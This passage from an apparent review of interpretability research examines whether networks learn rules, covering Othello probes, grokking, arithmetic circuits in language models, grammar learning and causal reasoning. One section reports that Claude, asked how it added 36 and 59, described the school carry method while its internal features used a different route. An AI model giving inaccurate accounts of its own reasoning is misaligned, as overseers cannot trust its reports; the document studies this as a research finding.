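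A stronger test would take two different openings that lead to the same board, make the same edit to the represented board after each, and check whether the predicted moves change in the same way. If they do, the model draws on one shared representation of the board. If they don't, it may have a separate representation for each kind of history. In the taxi models, an experimenter could similarly take two routes to the same intersection, move the represented intersection a few blocks after each, and check whether the next turns suit the new location.

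Even when editing a model's internal board changes its predicted moves as expected, the model may also have other ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which Othello-GPT first represents the whole board correctly with the layer at which it first predicts the legal moves correctly. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be playable, so simple cues may be enough. But edits to the internal board still worked in this part of the game, with 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without an edit. The researchers suggest that the model may contain more than one circuit for finding legal moves, or may make a rough guess in its early layers and later use the board to refine it.

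## Do networks do arithmetic by an algorithm or by many rules of thumb?

Arithmetic allows a sharper test than Othello, where it is hard to say whether hundreds of pattern detectors amount to the rule for legal moves. There are several known ways to add two numbers, and each produces different intermediate quantities that researchers can look for inside a network. The clearest results come from tiny transformers that learn only one operation. Large language models also learn to add, as a by-product of predicting text, but the evidence about how they do it is harder to interpret.

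### Generalising long after memorising

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by p, as a clock does with 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on operations of this kind. Each training example was an equation a ∘ b = c with an arbitrary symbol for every number, so the symbols themselves did not show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on part of the full table of equations and tested it on the rest.

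A network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little for 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. The researchers called this late jump grokking.

The wait depends on how much of the table the network sees. When the operation was combining rearrangements of five objects and the network had 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 percent would make the wait five to eight times as long. Weight decay, a training penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other settings. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training budget, even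 with 95 percent of the table.

Grokking alone doesn't show that a network has discovered an algorithm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which has no layers where a mechanism could form. Researchers have to look at a network's weights to find out what it has learned.

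### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network's method is easiest to see on a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees. To compute 9 + 5, turn the numbers into the angles 270° and 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and two identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

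cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 270° and 150°, the results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. To find the answer, the network scores each candidate hour c as cos(60° − 30°c). The score is 1 for c = 2, 0.87 for the neighbouring hours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is opposite 2 on the dial.

With 113 positions instead of 12, neighbours are hard to tell apart, because the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right answer 1. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from five circles. Adding 1 moves a number 14 positions along the first circle and 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions along the others. The right answer gets the top score on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores nearly as high on one circle usually scores much lower on another. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and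 the best wrong answer about 2.6.

The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A formula made of five such cosines explains 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowers the loss on new pairs. Removing any one of the five circles from the output raises the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowers it by 70 percent, so the rest of the output is mostly noise. Without the ten directions from which it reads the cosines and sines, the network predicts worse than uniform guessing.

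Because they knew the finished mechanism, they could measure how much of it existed earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers and did not use the five circles. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circles, and its answers on the training pairs came to depend on them, but its loss on new pairs stayed high. The loss on new pairs fell suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

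This fits the description-length argument well. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger weights than storing five circles, so weight decay provides the missing penalty for complexity. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. But Power and colleagues' network grokked division without weight decay, so something else in the training procedure can also favour the general solution.

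*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, which differ in how efficiently they use the weights. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues used this account to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on too little data, and their experiments confirmed the prediction. The regression models described earlier also memorised when their pool of training tasks was too small.

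### The same sums by another method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza. They call the addition of angles the Clock.

In the Pizza method, the network averages the positions of the two numbers. On a clock face, the point midway between 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to 7. The midpoint of 8 and 6 also lies towards 7, while the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1, on the opposite side. All pairs that sum to 2 have their midpoints on the line between 1 and 7, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on. This fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, but the first pair sums to 2 and the second to 4.

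The networks compensate by running several imperfect copies of the method on circles with different spacings. One Pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right with a single circle and 91.4 percent with three. A network that uses this method should be less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. A formula that includes this effect explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

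Small changes in design determine which algorithm appears. The Clock algorithm has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, and it appeared in networks whose attention the researchers held constant. When they varied the strength of attention or the width of the network, the networks switched sharply between the two algorithms.

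Either method can fill in the whole table, but neither works outside it. The weights fix the spacing of the circles, so a network trained on addition modulo 59 can't add modulo 60 without more training. A person who understands clocks only needs to be told the new number of hours.

### Neurons that vote

Large language models add numbers with the same network that processes all their other text. Researchers usually study sums in which each number, including the answer, is a single token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that answers of more than one token would mix the mechanism for arithmetic with the one for writing a number in several pieces. The findings therefore concern fairly small numbers, which the models add in one step without written working.

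In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, that were trained to predict the next token but not fine-tuned on arithmetic. They first looked for the circuit, the smallest set of components that produces the answers. In Llama, a few attention components copy the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. At that position, neurons in layers from about the middle of the network onwards raise the scores of particular answers. When the researchers replaced all activity outside the circuit with its average, the model retained 96 percent of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

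Most of these neurons respond to a pattern a person can recognise. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Another might respond because the first number is even. Each raises the score of the correct answer, 158, only slightly, but their combined effect gives it the highest score. The researchers could match 91 percent of the most important neurons to such heuristics, though they counted an overlap of as little as 60 percent of the cases as a match.

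They then removed neurons to test whether the heuristics matter. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it applies to from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and had a smaller effect on other sums. Accuracy didn't fall further because each sum relies on several heuristics. When the researchers instead removed neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a particular sum, the model did much worse than when they removed the same number of other neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

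Pythia also showed no late switch like the one in grokking. Heuristics were already the main source of its correct answers in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, and they built up gradually from then on.

The heuristics don't always produce the correct answer. The problems Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so a shortage of relevant heuristics doesn't seem to explain the errors. On average, the matching neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the problems Llama got wrong.

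### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who also worked on the oscillator study, reached a different conclusion about addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right.

The researchers found that the models represent a number a by a straight line and four circles, with the values

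a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with a circle makes a helix. If the circle has period 10, the helix is like a spiral staircase on which steps 6, 16 and 26 lie directly above one another. A number's position on that circle shows its last digit, its position on a circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even, and its position along the line shows its approximate size.

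A model can then add by turning the circles, as in the Clock. For 36 + 59, the period-10 circle turns through 216° and then 324°. The total is 540°, or one and a half turns, so the sum ends in 5. The period-100 circle turns through 129.6° and then 212.4°, a total of 342°, which corresponds to 95. Using several circles may protect the answer from noise. When the researchers tried to add using only the straight line in GPT-J, fewer than 20 percent of sums below 100 were correct, although the line fitted the numbers with an R² of 0.997.

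To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it one sum, inserted its activations for a number from another sum, and measured how far its output moved towards the other sum's answer. Inserting only the nine values of the fitted helix had 86 percent of the effect of inserting the full activations, compared with 74 percent for a general-purpose summary of the same size. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the number's entire representation.

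In GPT-J, attention carries the helices of both numbers to the equals sign. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1 percent of the neurons perform most of this computation. When the researchers replaced them with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75 percent of its original performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step in their account, which combines two helices into one, though they suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities. The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which they think probably uses a modified algorithm. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5 in GPT-J, the helix had less effect than the general-purpose summary.

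### 36 + 59 in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that had further training after pretraining. The researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). They train a more readable network to imitate the model's neurons with "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They then trace which features lead to an answer and change those features in the original model to see whether the output changes as expected.

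For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- The rough path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The exact path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, since anything between 90 and 100 would give 95. An estimate just outside that range would give 85 or 105, which is off by exactly 10.

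GPT-J often makes this kind of mistake. Among its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent were too low by 10 and 28 percent too high by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the low answers were no more common when the sum required carrying, which suggests that a failure to carry the 1 doesn't explain them. They attribute the errors to the way GPT-J reads the answer from the helix, a step that also gives high scores to the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right one.

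When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the features that produced the answer were those of the rough and exact paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence of how it calculates.

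The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside ordinary sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps predict that an interval of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. It's also active when Claude predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Claude thus reuses part of its addition mechanism in tasks that never mention addition, and such reuse is one test of whether a model has learned a rule.

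The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they don't estimate how much of Claude's arithmetic works this way.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that follows the period-10 circle is most active for sums with a particular last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues could classify it as a heuristic for that digit. A neuron that follows the period-100 circle is active over a range of results, so they could classify it as a heuristic for that range. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and traced addition to a small share of neurons in the middle and later layers, so they were probably looking at many of the same neurons.

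Neither the 96 percent figure nor the 91 percent figure shows which account is right. The first measures how well the circuit works, whatever its neurons are doing, and the second is a share of neurons, not of correct answers. Removing neurons shows that the model needs them, but it would need them under either account. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their own description more rigorously by replacing the neurons with formulas. The results support the helix in GPT-J, but performance fell after the replacement, so the model may also use other methods.

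The bigger disagreement is about how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of heuristics, whereas the helix account has two ordered stages. In GPT-J, the evidence favours the stages, because neurons before layer 19 respond mainly to the separate numbers and later ones mainly to their sum. But the heuristic account isn't entirely unordered, because some of its neurons respond to a single number and pass information to later layers. The evidence for the helix is weaker in Llama, so different models may add in different ways.

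Claude's digit features suggest how the accounts might fit together. A model can add last digits by using trigonometry to rotate around a circle with ten positions, or by memorising the result for each of the 100 pairs. The step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate may be a table of memorised results. Researchers could test this by removing the neurons that respond to 6 plus 9, which should mainly break sums with those last digits if GPT-J uses a table, but many other sums too if it uses trigonometry.

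More recent work has not settled the question. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open". *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines ten components involved when Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. Four are causally redundant, though some of these four carry signals that suggest they contribute to the answer.

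### When do heuristics add up to an algorithm?

One could argue that a set of heuristics that covers every case is an algorithm. This is convincing for sums of two-digit numbers, where a table of 100 digit pairs and an estimate of size can replace a list of 10,000 sums. The method taught in school relies on the same memorised table. Researchers also readily call the Clock network's method an algorithm, even though it combines scores from five circles, none of which clearly separates the right answer from its neighbours.

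The school method works for numbers of any length because it repeats one step and passes the carry along. The two-path method needs a more precise estimate as the numbers grow, because the estimate must always be within about 5 of the true sum. That is an error of about 5 percent for a sum near 100, but only about 0.0005 percent for a sum near a million. A model could also have exact paths for the tens and hundreds digits, but each would need the carry from the digit to its right.

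Nikankin and colleagues draw a similar contrast with Othello, where heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves reliably. An Othello board has only 64 squares, whereas numbers can be arbitrarily large. They also caution that models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, may work differently, since the methods people use depend on separating the digits. A model that writes out its working can also store the carry in the text, which it can't do when it answers in one step.

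### One rule in several pieces

Even heuristics that give all the right answers may be a poor basis for learning something new. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". The network stores a single regularity as several disconnected and partly redundant pieces (fracture), and functions that should be independent interfere with one another (entanglement). The paper challenges the common belief that representations improve as models grow. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that such flaws may show up only under causal intervention.

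Some of the arithmetic findings fit the hypothesis. Subtraction reverses addition, so a network could use many of the same neurons for both, yet about 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B are unique to that operation. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it handles two-digit and three-digit numbers separately. A method it learned for two-digit numbers might not work for three-digit numbers.

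Other findings count against the idea that networks' representations are fractured and entangled. Claude uses the same feature for 6 plus 9 in sums, tables and citations. A fractured model would have a separate feature for each. In the network that adds modulo 113, the five circles are partly redundant but hardly entangled, since 433 of its 512 neurons each have most of their activity explained by a single circle.

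## Have language models learned the rules of grammar and meaning?

Text is direct data about grammar, because speakers follow grammar when they build sentences. By contrast, a language model learns about a planet's motion only from people's descriptions of it. Grammar also matters in nearly every sentence, so its rules should be among the first that a model learns from text. Meaning is harder to learn, because it connects words to things outside the text.

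### Grammars written by experimenters

Nobody has a complete list of the rules of English, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote their own context-free grammars, which build a string by repeatedly replacing symbols. In a toy grammar for English, "sentence" becomes "noun phrase" followed by "verb phrase", "noun phrase" becomes "the" followed by "noun", and so on until only words remain.

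Their grammars have seven levels. A starting symbol becomes two or three symbols, each of those becomes two or three more, and after six rounds only the digits 1, 2 and 3 remain. A string can be up to 3⁶ = 729 digits long, and about half the strings from the hardest grammar are longer than 247. With only three digits, the same short run can come from many different symbols, so a reader often can't tell where one phrase ends and the next begins without considering much of the string. A grammar extracted from English newspaper text is far easier. Its sentences average 28 tokens, and a transformer with about 100,000 weights can learn it.

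The researchers trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 86 million weights, on 4.9 billion tokens of fresh strings. They then gave the models the first 50 digits of new strings, or nothing at all, and the finished strings usually obeyed the grammar. The hardest grammar produces perhaps 10⁸⁰ strings, so the models could not have memorised them, and random digits would almost never form a valid one. Judging by the paper's estimates, the best design's loss on this grammar was less than 0.1 percent above the lowest possible.

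Linear probes found the phrase structure in the last layer, although the training data contained only digits. For each digit, the probes predicted the symbol it descended from at each level of the grammar. On the hardest grammar, they were at least 93 percent accurate at every level for the best model design, compared with 45 to 71 percent for an untrained network. The activations at or right next to the end of a phrase were enough to identify it. For DeBERTa, a transformer that learns to fill in missing tokens instead of predicting the next one, accuracy was only 77.5 percent on the largest phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that nearby tokens are usually enough to fill a gap, so DeBERTa's training does little to encourage tracking the whole structure.

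A standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves small pieces and combines them. If the first four digits can form a B, the next five can form a C, and the grammar allows A to become B C, then all nine can form an A. A transformer doing this would need to look back from the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase before it. The model's attention showed this pattern, even after the researchers subtracted the average effect of distance.

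Allen-Zhu and Li call this strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, but one of their controls weakens the case. They built a transformer whose attention always averages over fixed stretches of past tokens, regardless of content, so it can't selectively attend to the ends of phrases. On the hardest grammar, its predictions were closer to the true probabilities than those of the original GPT-2 design, and phrase structure was about as easy to read from its activations as from those of the best design. The published version of the paper describes uniform attention as "surprisingly effective". Looking back to phrase ends is therefore not the only way to learn these grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li also didn't edit the phrase symbols in the activations, so it is unclear whether the models use them to predict the next digit.

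When the researchers replaced about 15 percent of the opening digits with random digits, only about 30 percent of the models' completions were valid continuations of the undamaged opening. Adding errors to the training data raised this to between 60 and 82 percent, depending on the kind of error, and putting errors in a tenth of the data was enough to get this improvement. The failures on damaged openings resemble the taxi models' failures after detours, but they are weaker evidence against a learned rule, because a grammar doesn't specify how to continue a string that already breaks it.

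These grammars also never allow a phrase to contain another phrase of the same kind, because each symbol belongs to one level and rules only lead downwards. This is an important difference from English, where clauses can contain clauses without any fixed limit. The experiments show that a transformer can learn a complicated hierarchy of fixed depth, but they don't test nesting deeper than the training examples. *Opening the black box of language acquisition* (2024) adds that it is unclear what a machine's success on artificial languages reveals about the human capacity for language.

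### Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical

For real languages, researchers often use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one feature and of which only one is grammatical. They compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences, so the test doesn't require the model to interpret the word "grammatical". One pair is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". A model that relied on neighbouring words would give "is" the higher probability, because "cabinet is" is a more common sequence than "cabinet are", while a model that had learned the agreement rule would match the verb to "keys".

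The probability a model assigns to a sentence is an imperfect measure of grammaticality, because it also depends on how common the words are and how plausible the described event is. "The laptop bought the teacher" is grammatical but improbable. Comparing minimal pairs reduces this problem, because the two sentences differ in grammaticality but are otherwise almost the same.

Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical can give a different answer. In 2023 Dentella and colleagues asked three models for grammaticality judgments and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Lupyan cites his work with Jennifer Hu and others, in which ChatGPT-4's judgments matched the standard rules of grammar better than people's did. The same work found that models trained only to predict the next token distinguish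 grammatical sentences by probability but appear unable to judge them explicitly. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, such models also struggled to write ungrammatical or truly meaningless sentences on request. Both abilities seem to appear after fine-tuning on small sets of instructions that contain no grammaticality judgments. The knowledge of grammar therefore probably comes from next-token training, while later training lets the model report it.

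### Languages that no human could learn

Linguists call a language impossible if children could not acquire it as they acquire a native language. A standard example is a language with a rule that depends on counting words, such as one that puts a verb's ending four words after the verb. The rules of human languages depend on phrases instead. Noam Chomsky has argued that language models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones and so can't explain why human languages have the form they do.

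Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by altering English text in various ways and training a separate GPT-2 on each version. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), the models had more difficulty with the impossible languages than with English, ending with higher perplexity. Perplexity is two raised to the average loss in bits, and it measures how many equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. Hunter (2025) pointed out a confound in the design. His reanalysis leaves open whether the models prefer rules based on phrases to rules based on counting, the difference that matters most to Chomsky's argument.

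Later results are mixed. Yang and colleagues tested more languages in 2025 and found that GPT-2 tends to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but that its perplexity doesn't always separate the two. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) concludes that LLMs fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. It compares each language with its altered versions and all the languages with one another. Part of its test is very demanding, because it checks whether differences between versions of one language are large compared with differences between languages. Perplexity varies between real languages for many reasons, including how the software splits their words into tokens. An altered English could therefore have a lower perplexity than real Finnish even if every alteration made a language harder to learn.

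*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found a large gap in favour of natural language. A small GPT-2 reached a loss of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version with a negation rule based on parity, and 1.81 on reversed text. Reversal is an interesting case because it removes no information. The probability of a whole text is the same whether one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens from the front or from the back:

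P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) … P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = P(xₙ) P(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ) … P(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ).

So an ideal predictor would have the same total loss in both directions. The gap must come from the network's inductive bias or from some detail of the set-up, such as the way reversed text splits into tokens. One training run per language isn't enough to determine which.

Chomsky's claim, if true, would show that language models are poor theories of human learning, but not that they learn only surface patterns. A rule based on counting four words is still a rule, and a network that learned it perfectly would be a more general rule learner than a child.

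### What counts as knowing a grammar?

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, argue that language models do learn real linguistic structure and that linguists should use them as evidence, though not as a replacement for linguistic theory. Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky in explaining language with a formal system of rules, have objected. Murphy and colleagues asked ChatGPT to draw a tree, in the notation of Chomsky's Minimalist syntax, for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". ChatGPT failed, and they concluded in 2025 that it doesn't represent the fundamental principles of linguistic structure.

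Lupyan calls this argument absurd because his five-year-old uses language very well and can't draw a tree either. He is right that the test confuses applying a rule with stating it. The sentence is also an odd choice because it is ungrammatical and so has no complete tree. The doctor, the nurse and the hospital each need a verb, but the sentence has only two. People often fail to notice the missing verb.

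Lupyan's own standard is too generous in another way. He judges models by use, citing ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and models that pass the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. But ordinary conversation consists mostly of familiar constructions, which a model could also handle with a good set of surface patterns. Minimal pairs with misleading neighbouring words are better evidence of a rule, because the surface pattern and the rule lead to different answers.

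### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Even a model with perfect grammar might not know what its sentences mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that it could not learn this from text alone. The argument grew out of a long discussion on Twitter in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, and it has four premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
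2. A model trained only to predict text receives only forms.
3. Forms alone don't contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. A system without the relation will eventually use language differently from people who have it.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages by an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know which objects "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but it satisfies her by replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus has no useful answer.

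One objection to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning is that a word's meaning is its use. They answer that use involves real people with purposes, and that patterns in text are only a trace of it. Their definition is reasonable, but it narrows their conclusion. They accept that a model might learn "deep syntax" from form alone, including a sentence's network of semantic relations, such as who did what to whom. Much of what a model would need to follow a story is therefore outside their claim.

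Another reply is that text contains more than form. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read all the Java programs on GitHub and must predict what a new program will output. They consider this impossible, since the model has never seen a program run. Colleagues pointed out that many programs include tests that list inputs with their correct outputs. Bender and Koller concede that these tests provide partial grounding, but say that developers would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret them. That seems unnecessary, because a model lowers its loss by predicting the 49 in a line that checks the square of 7, whether or not anyone has told it what a test is.

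Whether forms contain enough information depends on what one wants to recover. In unsupervised translation, a model learns to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no sentence paired with its translation. Bender and Koller admit that high accuracy on this task would seem to contradict their conclusion, and say it might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. That answer protects their argument but rules out translation as a natural test of it. Their argument is much stronger for reference. The octopus could learn from messages that coconuts are hard, round and grow on palms, and still be unable to pick one out on a beach.

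The weakest premise is that language use must eventually diverge. People always have new things to say, so Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This is true of a look-up table but not of a learner with rules, since a finite grammar can produce unlimited sentences. An octopus that had worked out how the islanders' words for sticks, points and bears relate could give good advice without having seen a stick. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots handle such questions easily. They aren't strict counterexamples, because they have had further training and often images too, but the scenario no longer illustrates an obvious limit.

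Bender and Koller's warning about tests of meaning has held up better. They cite a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues in which the language model BERT seemed able to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But BERT relied heavily on whether the two sentences shared words, and its accuracy fell well below chance on examples the researchers wrote to make that cue misleading.

### Instructions that work against familiar patterns

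In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to separate meaning from familiarity in a similar way. They described invented languages in plain English, without examples, and chose rules whose correct outputs look very unlike normal text. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with and without written reasoning, OLMo-2-32B and Llama-3-70B, with 50 runs for each model and rule. Only Llama had no training after pretraining. A search of eight large training datasets found no sign of the tasks.

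Their first family of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. In one condition the models wrote an ordinary story. In another, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story. In the last, it described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeated what was in the prompt, the last two conditions would give similar results. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list:

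| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | New language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen, without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Qwen reasons in English, which lowers its share. When the researchers removed the reasoning, its share for the new language rose to 62.9 percent. Llama's results in the last two conditions did not differ reliably.

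In another family of prompts, the models had to add a second, irrelevant verb after every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When one version of the prompt also said that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning in all the models, even though related words tend to occur together.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems, each with 15 or more constraints. In one task, "-qw" marks the past in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the endings gives the wrong tense. All the models' answers were closer to the answer key than random strings were. The other translation task used mainly digits and punctuation, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the median was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and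 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

The exact matches are hard to explain by word co-occurrence, and they count against the strong "stochastic parrot" view that the study tests. But that view is easier to refute than the position of many sceptics, who accept that models learn more abstract patterns. The study also tests whether a model can follow a rule stated in the prompt, which is different from finding a rule in data.

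Zimmerman and colleagues go further and claim that the strong view fails even for models with only next-token training. The evidence for this is thin. Llama failed to separate the two story conditions that mattered most and scored zero on the translation that ruled out copying. Its better result on the other translation could come partly from reusing pieces of the prompt, which would also score higher than random strings. The main remaining evidence is the verb task, where Llama's choices did shift in the instructed direction.

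## Can a model learn causes from text it only observes?

A model can in principle learn grammar from sentences alone, but causes are harder to learn. A causal claim such as "smoking causes cancer" implies that fewer people would get cancer if people smoked less. During next-token training, a language model only reads what people wrote and changes nothing in the world, so some researchers conclude that it can learn which things go together but not which cause which. A mathematical theorem supports this conclusion but applies less directly to text than it first seems to.

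### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

- Seeing: how probable is Y when someone observes X? This is P(Y | X). Do people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often?
- Doing: how probable is Y if someone makes X happen? This is P(Y | do(X)). Would handing out lighters cause cancer?
- Imagining otherwise: what would have happened in a particular case if X had been different? Would this patient be healthy if he had never smoked?

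The question of what a planet does when someone halves its star's mass belongs to the second level.

Knowing how often two variables occur together doesn't settle what happens when someone changes one of them. Suppose that X and Y are each 1 half the time and agree 90 percent of the time. Whether X causes Y or Y causes X, both are 1 in 45 percent of records, both are 0 in another 45 percent, and they differ in the remaining 10 percent. But the effect of setting X to 1 depends on which is the cause. If X causes Y, Y then equals 1 with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, setting X doesn't affect Y, just as pushing a barometer's needle doesn't affect the weather, so Y still equals 1 with probability 0.5.

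A model trained to predict these records can't learn whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Its lowest possible loss is 1 bit for X and 0.47 bits for Y either way, and neither more records nor a larger network changes that. In the causal hierarchy theorem, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved more generally that, without causal assumptions, observations almost always leave some questions about the effects of interventions unanswered.

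Knowing the effects of interventions is also not enough to answer the counterfactual questions of the third level. Suppose X causes Y in one of two ways. In the first, Y copies X, but a random error flips it 10 percent of the time. In the second, Y always copies X in 80 percent of people, is always 1 in 10 percent, and is always 0 in the other 10 percent. Every experiment on X gives the same frequencies in both cases. But the cases differ on what Y would have been with X = 0 for a person who had X = 1 and Y = 1. In the first case, there was no error, so Y would have been 0. In the second, the person might be one of those whose Y is always 1, so the probability that Y would have been 0 is only 8/9.

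Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of causation when there are more than two variables. If A and B are uncorrelated but each correlates with C, then C can't be the cause of both, because A and B would then correlate too. If there are no hidden variables, A and B must both be causes of C.

### Text contains experiments

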